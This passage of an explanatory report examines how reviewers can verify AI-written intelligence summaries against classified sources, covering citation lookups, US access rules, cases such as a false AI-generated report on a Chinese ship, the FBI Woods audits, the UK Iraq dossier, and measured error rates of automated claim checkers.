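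### What an identifier lookup catches

Looking up a citation's identifier in a catalogue shows whether the cited report exists. If the catalogue also displays the title and date, the reader can catch a citation to a report on the wrong subject or from the wrong month. The lookup cannot show whether the model distorted a correctly cited report or left something out.

At the rates Jeong measured, a lookup of 1,000 citations would flag about 7 that matched nothing. It would pass the other 993, of which about 158 would not support their claims by the main judge's estimate, or about 105 by Claude's. The lookup would therefore miss well over 90% of the bad citations.

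Lookups are still worth running, because people are poor at spotting invented references. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), such references are correctly formatted and almost indistinguishable from real ones until someone checks them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. They estimated that papers in four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, based on how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before language models became common. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references. About 85% of the invented references were still there, even though editors and peer reviewers could have looked them up. Reviewers of intelligence summaries often have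 less time and cannot search as widely.

A program could quickly look up every identifier in a summary by using ODNI's machine-readable format for source citations. ODNI has this format partly so that collectors can see how often analysts use their reports.

But someone has to investigate each failure before calling a citation invented. Jeong's first pass counted temporary database errors as missing papers, which inflated its count of fabrications more than tenfold. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Extracting text from the PDFs had broken some identifiers by dropping spaces, so real references looked invented. On a classified network, access limits would also cause false alarms, as in the duty officer's search.

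### Whether model summaries can meet the standards

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, argues that an AI tool must cite its source documents so that analysts can open them and match the information. The tool should also put text copied from a report in quotation marks and avoid adding its own interpretation. McMahon's example is a surveillance report on a driver who ran through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary saying the driver behaved "evasively" could cite the right report and still add a motive that the surveillance team had not recorded. If the summary quoted the report exactly, a reader with access could compare the words in seconds. A reader without access could not confirm the quotation, but could at least see where the model's own wording began.

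The US Air Force has published this problem as a research question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, submitted by the intelligence staff of the 55th Wing, asks how to verify that a model meets the standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. It cites Directive 203, the general directive on analytic standards, and asks whether model-written summaries can be trustworthy and reliable. The staff consider the ability to summarize everything the intelligence agencies know about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore". They also point out that a model may invent its sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did so.

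Published research has not yet established what a citation tells a reader who cannot open the source. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews work on models that collect and analyze public information. It counts intelligence as verified only if every claim is traceable to a source, confidence levels are well calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked the text for errors and hostile content. None of the papers it reviews shows a system meeting that standard in full. In one, models could produce structured drafts early in an investigation, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on the harder task of identifying who was behind a complex cyberattack.

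## Retrieving the original report under time pressure

A reviewer who has found a cited report in a catalogue still has to get permission to read it and get to a computer that holds it before the decision is due. For American intelligence staff, the main rules on permission are in ODNI's Directive 501, *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information Within the Intelligence Community* (2009). The directive treats reports as national assets and gives agencies a "responsibility to provide" them to one another.

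### From finding a report to reading it

Under the directive, each agency appoints stewards, senior officials who decide who may receive its reports. Stewards must make those reports discoverable by automated search, so that staff can at least learn that they exist. A steward may limit searchers to a short description, but it must be detailed enough for them to judge whether the report is relevant, and the steward must explain how to request the rest.

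If the steward has approved a report in advance for automatic retrieval, the reviewer can open it at once. Otherwise she writes to the steward, stating her role and the task she needs the report for. She copies the request to the Sensitive Review Boards at her own agency and the steward's, which handle disputes over access. The steward must accept her account as proof of need-to-know unless he has specific information to the contrary.

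The steward can still refuse the reviewer's request if specific facts show that the risks of sharing the report "significantly" outweigh her need for it, or if sharing it would break a law, a court order or guidelines approved by the Attorney General. He must also weigh the risks of refusing, and the directive lists "incomplete or erroneous analytic judgments" among them. A reviewer who suspects a model's claim is wrong can therefore strengthen her request by quoting the claim and naming the decision that depends on it. The steward may also release only part of the report, which is enough if that part includes the passage behind the claim and any nearby caveats.

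Many reviewers can't use this procedure. It is open only to US persons who work for or on behalf of an intelligence agency, have a suitable clearance and a mission need, and are on their agency head's list of authorized staff. An allied officer does not qualify, nor does a commander outside the intelligence agencies. The duty officer in the patrol-boat example might not qualify either.

Some reports never appear in a search. An agency head can exempt a report from discovery if confirming its existence would endanger sources, methods or activities, or compromise a criminal or national security investigation. An agency head can also exempt a report because of a conflict with legal or privacy protections. The exemption applies while the Director of National Intelligence considers it.

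Members of the review boards can normally see exempt reports and may request them for particular colleagues. In the tanker example, a board member might be the only person at the analyst's agency who could notice that a hidden report contradicted the summary. But each agency appoints only a few members, all of them senior, and a member would first have to know about the summary.

### When the steward refuses

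ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) sets time limits for each stage of a dispute, in business days:

| Stage | Limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The steward sends both boards a refusal with written reasons | 10 | 10 |
| The requester's board consults her and decides whether to dispute the refusal | 5 | 15 |
| The two boards try to settle the dispute | 7 | 22 |
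| If they fail, they forward it to the Director's office | 3 | 25 |
| A review group checks the file and passes it to the Director | 15 | 40 |
| The Director decides | None | No limit |

A dispute can take eight working weeks to reach the Director. If it concerns a legal restriction, the boards get another ten business days to consult lawyers. If the agencies and the Director still cannot resolve it, the Attorney General decides.

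These are upper limits, and a steward could approve a request within minutes. The boards have to record every request and its outcome, so the agencies should know how long requests take in practice.

A requester can ask for faster review if, for example, lives are at risk or a policy decision is time-critical. The boards or the Director must then make "every effort" to resolve the dispute as soon as possible, but the guidance sets no limit in hours. Faster review applies only to the dispute and does not clearly shorten the ten days the steward has to issue a refusal. The rules for originator-controlled reports are stricter, with a 24-hour limit for time-critical requests.

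A reviewer who gets the report may still need to talk to the originating agency's steward. ODNI's *Subsequent Use of Information* (2010) makes recipients responsible for judging a report's quality and reliability as best they can, and encourages them to contact the steward, who must help them "fully and substantially". In a phone call, the reviewer might learn that the source has since changed his story, which she could not learn by comparing the claim with the report. The receiving agency bears the risk of using the information, whatever the steward tells her.

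### Moving a document between networks

Even after the steward approves the request, the report may be on a network that the reviewer's terminal cannot reach. How hard it is to move the report depends largely on the direction of the transfer.

When a file moves up from the Secret network to the Top Secret one, the main danger is that it carries malicious code. Software scans the file and may convert it to a simpler format. Some connections use a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so nothing can leak back down.

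When a file moves to a less classified network, the main danger is disclosure. A report classified Top Secret overall cannot go onto the Secret network intact. Someone with the authority must first extract the Secret portions or approve a version at the lower level. A program called a guard then inspects the file, typically checking the markings, searching for forbidden terms and looking for hidden content such as comments or deleted text. A person may have to examine photographs and scanned pages, which are harder for software to judge. If no guard connects the two networks, authorized staff may carry the file across on a disc, scanning it and logging the transfer.

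These steps can be quick, but each may involve a different person, who may not be on duty at night. The reviewer also receives only an extract, which may omit the caveat she needed to see. If she has the necessary access, it is often better to read the whole report at a terminal on the higher network. For a summary that draws on several classification levels, she should generally work from the highest network she is allowed to use, because it is far easier to move Secret reports up to that network than to move Top Secret reports down.

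### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen revealed in September that the report was false. Their CNN story relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode, and the other press accounts repeat the story without independently confirming it.

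An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the information came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

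The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN, which cited two sources saying that armed personnel were getting ready to board and two saying that military planes were already in the air.

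*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts that officials examined the intelligence underlying the report only just before the planned operation. They discovered the chatbot's mistake and halted the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The ship continued its voyage.

Checking the underlying intelligence worked, but it happened very late, and the published accounts give no reason for the delay. Access limits may have contributed. Agencies often keep signals intelligence in compartments, so some of the people who received the report may have been unable to open its sources. Or perhaps several of them could have opened the sources at any time but saw no reason to, because the report looked routine. Faster access would help only in the first case. In the second, commanders would need a rule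 that someone must open the sources before aircraft take off.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The accounts also leave out what prompted officials to look more closely. Officials apparently learned only then that AI had been involved, which suggests that the report carried no prominent notice of it.

It is also unclear whether any of the chatbot's sources mentioned nuclear components, so the claim may have been either distorted or invented.

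Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no single standard for verifying AI output. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures.

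### The school in Minab

The senators' request also covered a strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults. A later Bloomberg investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more. By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, although the first stages of its own damage assessment had indicated the strike was American.

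The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward without updating the database. The satellite imagery used for the strike was reportedly seven years old.

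The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Directive 501 requires agencies to build automated discovery into new systems and significant changes to existing ones, but the requirement is not retroactive.

No public account describes a model summarizing the target file, but suppose one had, and had written that the site was a naval base. A reviewer who opened the cited database entry would have found that it matched the claim. To learn that the claim was out of date, she would have had to search a separate tool that the citation did not mention. The known obstacle was that the systems did not connect. There is no public evidence that anyone lacked clearance to read the 2019 note.

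AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). According to earlier reports, Anthropic's Claude, inside the Maven system, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts are compatible if commanders relied on software to handle more targets than people could properly check. None of them establishes that a model's error caused the strike.

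The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

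Access restrictions did affect what happened after the strike. CNN's sources said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, even though the findings could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official attributed the investigation's delay to the need to examine failures going back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in October that the report would not be published until after November 3 at the earliest.

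### What a partial check can find

A reviewer with little time may open only some of a summary's sources. Suppose a summary contains 40 claims, each based on one report, and 3 of the claims misstate their reports. Retrieving and reading each report takes 10 minutes and the reviewer has 100, so she opens 10 at random.

She misses all 3 false claims only if they are all among the 30 she leaves unopened. Her chance of finding at least one is therefore

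$$1 - \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{40 \times 39 \times 38} \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. To raise the chance to 95% she would have to open 25 reports, which would take more than four hours. Her chance of finding all 3 with only 10 reports is about 1%. A random check of this size can give her good reason to distrust a summary, but it can't clear one.

Now suppose that 12 of the 40 claims, including 2 of the false ones, rest on reports she cannot open. She spends the same 100 minutes checking 10 of the other 28. Only one of those 28 is false, and her chance of finding it is 10 in 28, or 36%. Even if she checked all 28, she would miss the other two false claims.

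Her chances depend heavily on where the false claims are:

| False claims she cannot check | False claims she can check | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |

If errors were no more common in the closed reports than in the open ones, these possibilities would average out to 59%, the same as with full access. The restriction reduces her chance of detecting a problem only if errors are concentrated in the claims she cannot check. This is plausible because the analyst and supervisor who read the summary before her will have corrected some of the errors they could find, and they may have lacked access to some of the same reports. The remaining errors would then tend to be in claims that fewer people could check, so finding no errors in the claims she can check is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

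The calculation also treats all false claims as equally important. In the ship case, the decision to board depended on one claim, about the cargo. If that had been one of 40 claims in a summary, a reviewer who opened 10 sources at random would have had a 25% chance of checking it.

### Which reports to fetch first

Random selection helps estimate how reliable a summary is overall. Before an urgent decision, the reviewer should start with the claims that the decision depends on. She can identify them by asking, for each claim, whether the commander would still act if the summary left it out. Without the missiles, the patrol boat would be no reason to move a ship out of range, but the commander's choice would hardly change if the boat had left port a day earlier.

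If several claims matter this much, she should start with those most likely to be wrong. Claims that rest on a single report deserve early attention. Claims that the model reached by combining reports do too, because the conclusion may not appear in any of them. The same applies to claims about things that can change, such as the use of a building, if the evidence is several years old.

She should also consider how long reports take to arrive when deciding which to request first. She should request a closed report in the first few minutes and read the open ones while she waits. If she started with the reports that were easiest to open, she could spend her 100 minutes confirming ten minor claims and never request the report that mattered.

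She should also set aside time to search for newer or conflicting reports on the most important claim. In the Minab example, ten minutes looking for recent imagery of the site would have been more useful than ten minutes confirming that the database called it a naval base.

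## Delegating the check to someone who has access

In a delegated check, a reviewer who cannot open a source report before the deadline asks someone with access to compare the claim with the report and say whether they match. Nobody has to grant the reviewer a clearance or move the report between networks, but she has to rely on a comparison she did not see. American and British investigators have published detailed accounts of two cases in which officials relied on such checks of text written by people. In both cases, the checks were often careless or never took place.

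### From the claim to the verdict

In the patrol-boat example, the duty officer has four hours, and a colleague with access to the compartment works twenty minutes away. She should send him the model's sentence word for word: "The patrol boat that left port on May 3 was carrying anti-ship missiles." She should also tell him the identifier of the cited report, what decision depends on the claim, and when she needs an answer. If she asked only whether he had seen the report about missiles on the boat, he could truthfully say yes, and she still would not know whether the model had described it correctly.

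She also has to send the reasoning behind the sentence, because no single report supports the whole sentence. The model inferred that the crates the observer saw were the ones described in the compartmented report, and that they were still aboard when the boat left. A colleague asked only "Did the crates hold missiles?" would answer yes even if the compartmented report described crates at a different pier. With all three reports, he can compare the piers, the dates and the number of crates.

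Moving her question up to the Top Secret network is fairly easy, but he has to be careful about what he sends back. Suppose he finds that the source saw the cargo papers but not the cargo. That detail could identify the source, so he can tell her only that the evidence supports "was probably carrying" but not "was carrying". This answer reveals no more than the wording the originating agency has already approved for her headquarters.

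Agencies could agree on a few standard answers in advance: supported as written, supported with a stated change, unsupported, contradicted, or unable to judge. Even these answers disclose something; "contradicted", for example, reveals that the compartment holds evidence against the claim. If the rules forbid revealing this, the delegate has to give the weaker answer "unsupported", and the reviewer misses the most useful warning the delegate could have given. A reviewer could also reconstruct much of a report by sending twenty versions of a sentence, changing "missiles" to "torpedoes" or "mines", so someone has to keep track of all the answers given about a report.

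A delegate's verdict applies only to the exact wording they checked. If the model regenerates the summary overnight and drops the word "probably", the duty officer needs a new check.

### Choosing a delegate

The delegate must have read the source report, including any caveats near the cited passage. Someone who has only heard about the report can pass on another person's opinion but cannot compare the summary with it. The delegate also needs to know the subject well enough to notice when a technical detail makes no sense. The delegate should not have helped write the summary, because people tend to read an ambiguous passage as support for what they have already written.

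The table compares a colleague, the originating agency and a standing review cell (a small permanent team that checks other people's work). The entries are judgments based on each role, not measurements.

| Delegate | Access | Subject knowledge | Independence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague with access | The report, but usually not the file on its source | Often good, if the colleague works on the same subject | Weak if the colleague helped with the summary | Minutes to hours |
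| Originating agency | The report and the file on its source | Strong on the source, sometimes weaker on technical matters | No part in the summary, but a stake in its own report | Hours to days |
| Standing review cell | Only the compartments its members have joined | Broad, rarely deep | Strong | Depends on staffing and workload |

The originating agency is well placed to notice when a model has overstated its report, and it has little reason to defend the model's wording. It has more reason to defend the source, so its answer is better evidence that the claim matches the report than that the claim is true.

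A review cell avoids both the drafter's bias and the originator's, but its members need access to many compartments, and each person admitted to a compartment could leak its contents. Members of the Sensitive Review Boards already have unusually wide access, but checking claims is not their task. A program on the network that holds the report could also do the check.

### The FBI's Woods procedures

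Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the FBI can search the property or monitor the communications of a suspected foreign agent if a special court approves. The court hears only the government's side. Like a reviewer who cannot open the sources, its judges rely on the government's declaration that the facts in an application are sound. In November 2000 the court complained of errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods procedures, which are meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate".

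The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes how the procedures work. The agent in charge of the case collects a supporting document for every factual assertion in the surveillance application and puts it in a "Woods File". A supervisor then reviews the file and signs a form confirming that it supports every fact. To renew the surveillance, the agent has to verify the old facts again as well as the new ones.

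Two of the steps are delegated checks. If the application relies on a confidential human source, the agent who handles that source, or another authorized official, must confirm that the application describes the source's reliability and background accurately. If a supporting document is too closely held for the case agent to put it in the Woods File, staff at FBI headquarters can look at it and confirm that it supports the statement. The program manager who verifies such facts does so under penalty of perjury.

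The inspector general had already found a serious example of a missed check in a 2019 report on Crossfire Hurricane, the FBI's investigation into possible links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. Four surveillance applications overstated the record of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, giving the false impression that prosecutors had considered his earlier reporting reliable enough to use in court. The FBI's procedures required it to show the description to Steele's handling agent, who was available and qualified to check it. No one did, and he said he would not have approved it.

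### What the auditors found

To learn whether such failures were common, the inspector general's staff visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications concerning Americans or other US persons. Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four applications, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25 applications, with an average of about 20 per application and roughly 65 in the worst.

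About half of the applications contained facts from human sources, and many of those lacked the handling agent's confirmation. Sometimes the case agent was also the handling agent, so a signature would have added no independent judgment. Several agents said they verified only the new facts in a renewal because they had already checked the old ones. In one case, errors in the first application reappeared in every renewal.

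By the 2021 audit, the Justice Department had told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The department found no inaccurate statements in the other two, one of which had no Woods File. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General identified another 209 facts that the Woods File did not adequately support, although the FBI later found the evidence elsewhere. An inventory of more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020 found at least 183 missing or incomplete Woods Files.

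The department classed four of the 209 errors as material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision on probable cause:

- An application reported that the target had expressed support for an organization, but left out evidence that the remarks were meant to provoke law enforcement officers.
- The target supported a cause, and the application turned this into support for a particular group.
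- An application gave a date for the target's use of a financial account, although some of the evidence was several years older.
- An application omitted the required statement on a human source's reliability.

Of the other 205, 93 were facts that deviated from their source documents, 42 were wrong dates, 38 were typographical errors, 17 were facts for which nobody could find support, and 15 were facts credited to the wrong source. The department's threshold for a material error was fairly high. For example, one application said a target had returned from the specific country that worried counterintelligence staff, but the document named a country on another continent, and the department judged the error non-material.

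The U.S. Department of Justice announced the end of its review in August 2020 in the *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers*. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the statement reported two material errors and stressed that neither had invalidated the court's authorization. A later filing raised the number of material errors to four, and the department maintained that none of the 209 errors had undermined the court's findings of probable cause. The auditors did not judge materiality themselves, but they objected to public statements that seemed to tolerate error.

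The department's defense has some merit, since it flagged 64 of about 2,651 factual assertions, or 2.4%, in the first 14 applications it reviewed. But those applications averaged 189 assertions, so each would contain four or five flagged ones if they were spread evenly. A delegate who checked ten assertions chosen at random from one application would then have had only about a 22% chance of finding a flagged one. The auditors chose their sample by judgment, so these rates may not hold for FBI applications in general.

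### Why the signatures did not prevent the errors

The FBI's supervisors were supposed to catch such errors before an application reached the court. In most files, the only evidence of their review was a signature, so the auditors could not determine whether a supervisor had compared each fact with its document. The auditors also warned that confirmation bias could lead agents and supervisors who knew a case well to believe that a statement had support without looking for it. The auditors recommended that the FBI consider adding an independent check.

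FBI lawyers in each field office and lawyers from the Justice Department were already regularly reviewing a few applications after the court had approved them. For the eight offices, Horowitz counted 34 of these reviews, which covered 42 applications and found about 390 problems in 39 of them. The field offices knew in advance which applications the lawyers would examine and had time to gather missing documents, so the files may have been worse before the notice. FBI headquarters had the results but did not analyze them for patterns.

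The department's lawyers have since stopped giving advance notice, according to the 2021 audit. In May 2020 they also began looking for material facts that applications had left out, which the Woods procedures do not cover.

Neither the FBI nor its auditors were dealing with language models, so any lesson for a model's summary is an inference. Software could do much of the filing. A retrieval system's log of passages would help with facts whose support exists but is missing from the file. It would help less with the 93 deviations, because a document can be in the file and still not match the sentence, so someone has to read both.

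The delegate should therefore leave a record that another person can check. In the patrol-boat example, the colleague could note the exact sentence, the page he compared it with and the date, and keep the note on the Top Secret network. An auditor with access could later repeat the comparison. If the colleague just ticked a box marked "verified" for a summary of 40 claims, nobody could tell how many he had checked.

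The duty officer should also ask the person with access whether they know of anything in the compartment that contradicts the claim, as the second report did in the tanker example.

### The report British experts could not see

On September 24, 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body for British intelligence assessments, was responsible for its contents. Many of the government's technical experts worked in the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), where Brian Jones headed the branch for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. His staff thought Iraq had probably continued to produce chemical agents, but they objected to the claim in drafts that intelligence "shows" it had.

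On September 11 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) had issued a report that Iraq had accelerated production of chemical and biological agents. The information came from a new source "on trial", and SIS sent the report only to a few named officials. At a drafting meeting on September 17, an SIS representative told the DIS that very recent, sensitive intelligence supported the stronger wording, but Jones and his experts were not allowed to see that intelligence.

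The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* (2016) describes what happened to that assurance. An SIS officer telephoned Jones's superior, Paul Roper, to tell him briefly about the report and assured him that the two most senior DIS officials had seen it. Joe French, the chief of defence intelligence, had seen it, but his deputy, Tony Cragg, had not. French expected that the experts working on the dossier would at least learn the background. Scarlett thought that the DIS would see the report, and when the DIS's next comments did not mention the issue, he and his colleagues took the silence as assent. Each official could therefore assume that someone better placed had made the comparison.

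Jones arranged an informal delegated check, which he described in early 2004 in *There was a lack of substantive evidence*. After returning from leave on September 18, he found someone who belonged to the compartment, explained his staff's reservations and asked whether the hidden intelligence resolved any of them. The contact said it resolved none. Jones did not ask what the report contained, and the contact did not volunteer it.

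Jones could not judge the unnamed contact's reasoning, and the public has only his account of the conversation. But he published it about five months before an official review disclosed that SIS had withdrawn the report, so he was not claiming credit for a known result. Jones asked whether the evidence was good enough to remove specific doubts, which goes beyond checking that a claim is faithful to its source. A delegate who only looked for the claim of continued production would have found it in the September 11 report.

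The check did not change the dossier, which was published still saying that intelligence "shows" continued production. On September 19 Jones sent Roper a memo, copied to Cragg's office, recording that his branch had not seen such intelligence. In the passages the Iraq Inquiry published, he based his argument on what his staff had not seen and did not mention his contact's answer. Cragg read the memo after working hours and did not raise it with Scarlett, because the drafters already knew that the experts lacked access.

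### How the report fell apart

SIS had never been in direct contact with the person who supposedly supplied the information, only with an intermediary. By mid-February 2003 it knew that the intermediary had been lying to it for some time, but it did not tell the prime minister's office. On April 3, two weeks after the invasion of Iraq began, SIS reissued the September 11 report and a second one from the same chain to a wider readership that included the DIS.

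The second report, from September 23, had described chemical agents in linked hollow glass spheres. In the new version, SIS acknowledged that this was "remarkably similar" to a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*. One of the few original recipients had noticed the resemblance at the time, but the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that SIS had told the others about it before April.

In June 2003 SIS met the supposed supplier, who denied providing any of the material. SIS concluded that the intermediary had invented it and withdrew the reports on July 29. It sent the notice to most of the original recipients but not to the prime minister's office. Tony Blair, then prime minister, said he learned of the withdrawal through the Butler Review, an official inquiry into the prewar intelligence that published its findings in July 2004. In September 2004 SIS also withdrew other prewar reporting, including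 everything from the source called Curveball.

The Butler Review accepted that SIS had good reason to protect a promising new source, but concluded that SIS was "wrong" to keep such an important report from DIS experts who could have judged its credibility. It found nothing that would have made showing them the report impossible, and judged that withholding it had led to a stronger assessment of Iraqi chemical weapons production than the intelligence justified. The Iraq Inquiry agreed. The experts may not have recognized the fabrication, since they already considered continued production likely, but they would have had the chance to question the source's access and technical details before publication.

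The UK Government's reply, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), announced an agreed procedure for distributing sensitive reports more widely when necessary. The government also set up a standing team to review and challenge the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments. The procedure lets agencies bring in a delegate who knows the subject, and the team adds some independence from the drafters.

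Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee acted as a kind of delegate for the public. Its members read the hidden intelligence and reported in September 2003 that they understood the basis for senior officials' view. They left out that the head of SIS had told them in July that the intelligence had been withdrawn. Jones also pointed out that they were not expert analysts. The members could understand the basis for the view even if the evidence was poor, so saying that they did gave readers little reason to trust the dossier.

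### Applying the British case to a model's summary

A model's summary could easily set off a similar chain of assurances. Suppose the duty officer asks a supervisor about the missile claim, the supervisor asks a liaison officer, and the liaison officer replies that the compartmented reporting is "solid". Judging by the British case, the duty officer should ask who has read the report and whether that person has seen the model's exact sentence. If nobody can name someone who has done both, she has only an opinion about the report, not a delegated check.

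Software that routes these requests should treat a claim as unchecked if no one answers. If it accepted claims by default at the deadline, it would repeat the mistake of treating silence as agreement, and readers might not notice if checked and unchecked claims looked the same on the page.

She should also ask her colleague two separate questions, whether the report supports the wording and whether, knowing the report and the source's record, he would rely on the claim for this decision. He may be able to answer the first question in minutes. If he knows nothing about missiles or the source, he should decline the second and suggest someone who does.

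## Automated checks run on the network that holds the sources

A program on the Top Secret network could do the comparison that the duty officer asked her colleague to do. It would check every claim in a summary against the compartmented report, at any hour, and send her a one-word answer for each. In public tests, though, such programs accepted a sizeable share of unsupported claims, and even a one-word answer can disclose classified information.

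### From a summary to a verdict

The reviewer's software sends the summary up to the network that holds the reports, which is the easier direction for a transfer. A program there splits the summary into individual claims and fetches the passage each one cites, using an account with permission to read the reports. A language model compares each claim with its passage and returns one of three verdicts: "supported" if the passage states the claim, "contradicted" if the passage is incompatible with it, and "not found" otherwise. Only the verdict goes back down, because the guard between the networks can inspect a verdict from a fixed list far more easily than a paragraph of free text.

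Adams and Banerjee (2026), in *HemingwAI*, describe a checker of this kind from the defense contractor ASRC Federal. In a demonstration, a model expanded the military acronym PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". The checker marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". Testers particularly valued these links because the source manuals run to hundreds of pages. A reviewer without access to the manuals would see the mark but could not open the linked paragraph.

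Splitting a sentence can hide a bad inference. In the patrol-boat example, a program could find support for "the crew loaded crates" and for "the crates held anti-ship missiles" without checking that both reports described the same crates. The program has to test that link as a separate claim.

"Not found" is the hardest verdict to interpret. The report may not contain the claim, but the program may also have fetched the wrong passage, lacked access to the right report, or lost text before it reached the model. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) found that in 118 of 221 selected cases, their software had cut the passage containing the answer before the model received it. After they repaired the software, it kept the passage in all 221. They propose that a system record a reason whenever it cannot produce a measurement, instead of filling in a default score. A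 checker that did this would distinguish "the report does not contain this" from "the program could not check".

### How often checkers pass unsupported claims

A false pass is a "supported" verdict on a claim that its source does not support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) measured false passes on LLM-AggreFact, a public test set of 29,320 claims. Each claim comes with a document and a human judgment of whether the document supports it. Hobbs and Hinson's checker, which their company sells, combines three commercial models. Two inexpensive models read every claim. A more capable general-purpose model also reads the claim unless the first two are both confident that the document supports it. The program counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree.

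Averaged over the 11 datasets in the test, the combined checker passed about 23% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 18% of the supported ones. Each inexpensive model alone passed about a third of the unsupported claims but rejected only 11% or 12% of the supported ones. Results were worse on the dataset closest to an intelligence summary, which pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. The combined checker caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in that dataset, and one of the inexpensive models caught 21.

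In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) tested HAIMEDA, a checker they built for a German expert witness who assesses damaged medical devices and may not send case files to an outside service. Fixed rules compare dates, numbers and identifiers, so that "03.11.2024" matches "2024-11-03". For ordinary sentences, the program measures similarity to the source text. The researchers planted errors in material from real reports and ran 100 tests of each component. The checker detected 83% of the wrong dates, numbers and similar entries and 72% of the false statements. When they removed important statements instead, it detected 65% of the omissions.

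Automated checks are particularly weak at catching claims credited to the wrong source. *Beyond fabrication* examined papers by AI research agents, in which human annotators found 53 numerical claims that the right source did not support. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 19 of them, or 36%. All 19 were real numbers taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A model checking claims against several similar reports about one port would be prone to the same mistake.

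A rule-based program compared the words around each number with the labels in the agents' result files. It accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported claims, but it also failed to certify about half of the supported ones. An estimated 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another were traceable, so a reviewer who read "not found" as "false" would usually have been wrong.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found much lower error rates. Three model judges agreed with one human annotator on 90% to 95% of about 100 claims. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that the annotator considered unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. However, Gemini had already flagged half of the claims in the sample, which makes its misses look rarer than they would be in ordinary use. *The RAT* (2026) tested automated judges on a question-answering system. The judges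 recognized most successes but also accepted many failures, so they overstated how well the system worked.

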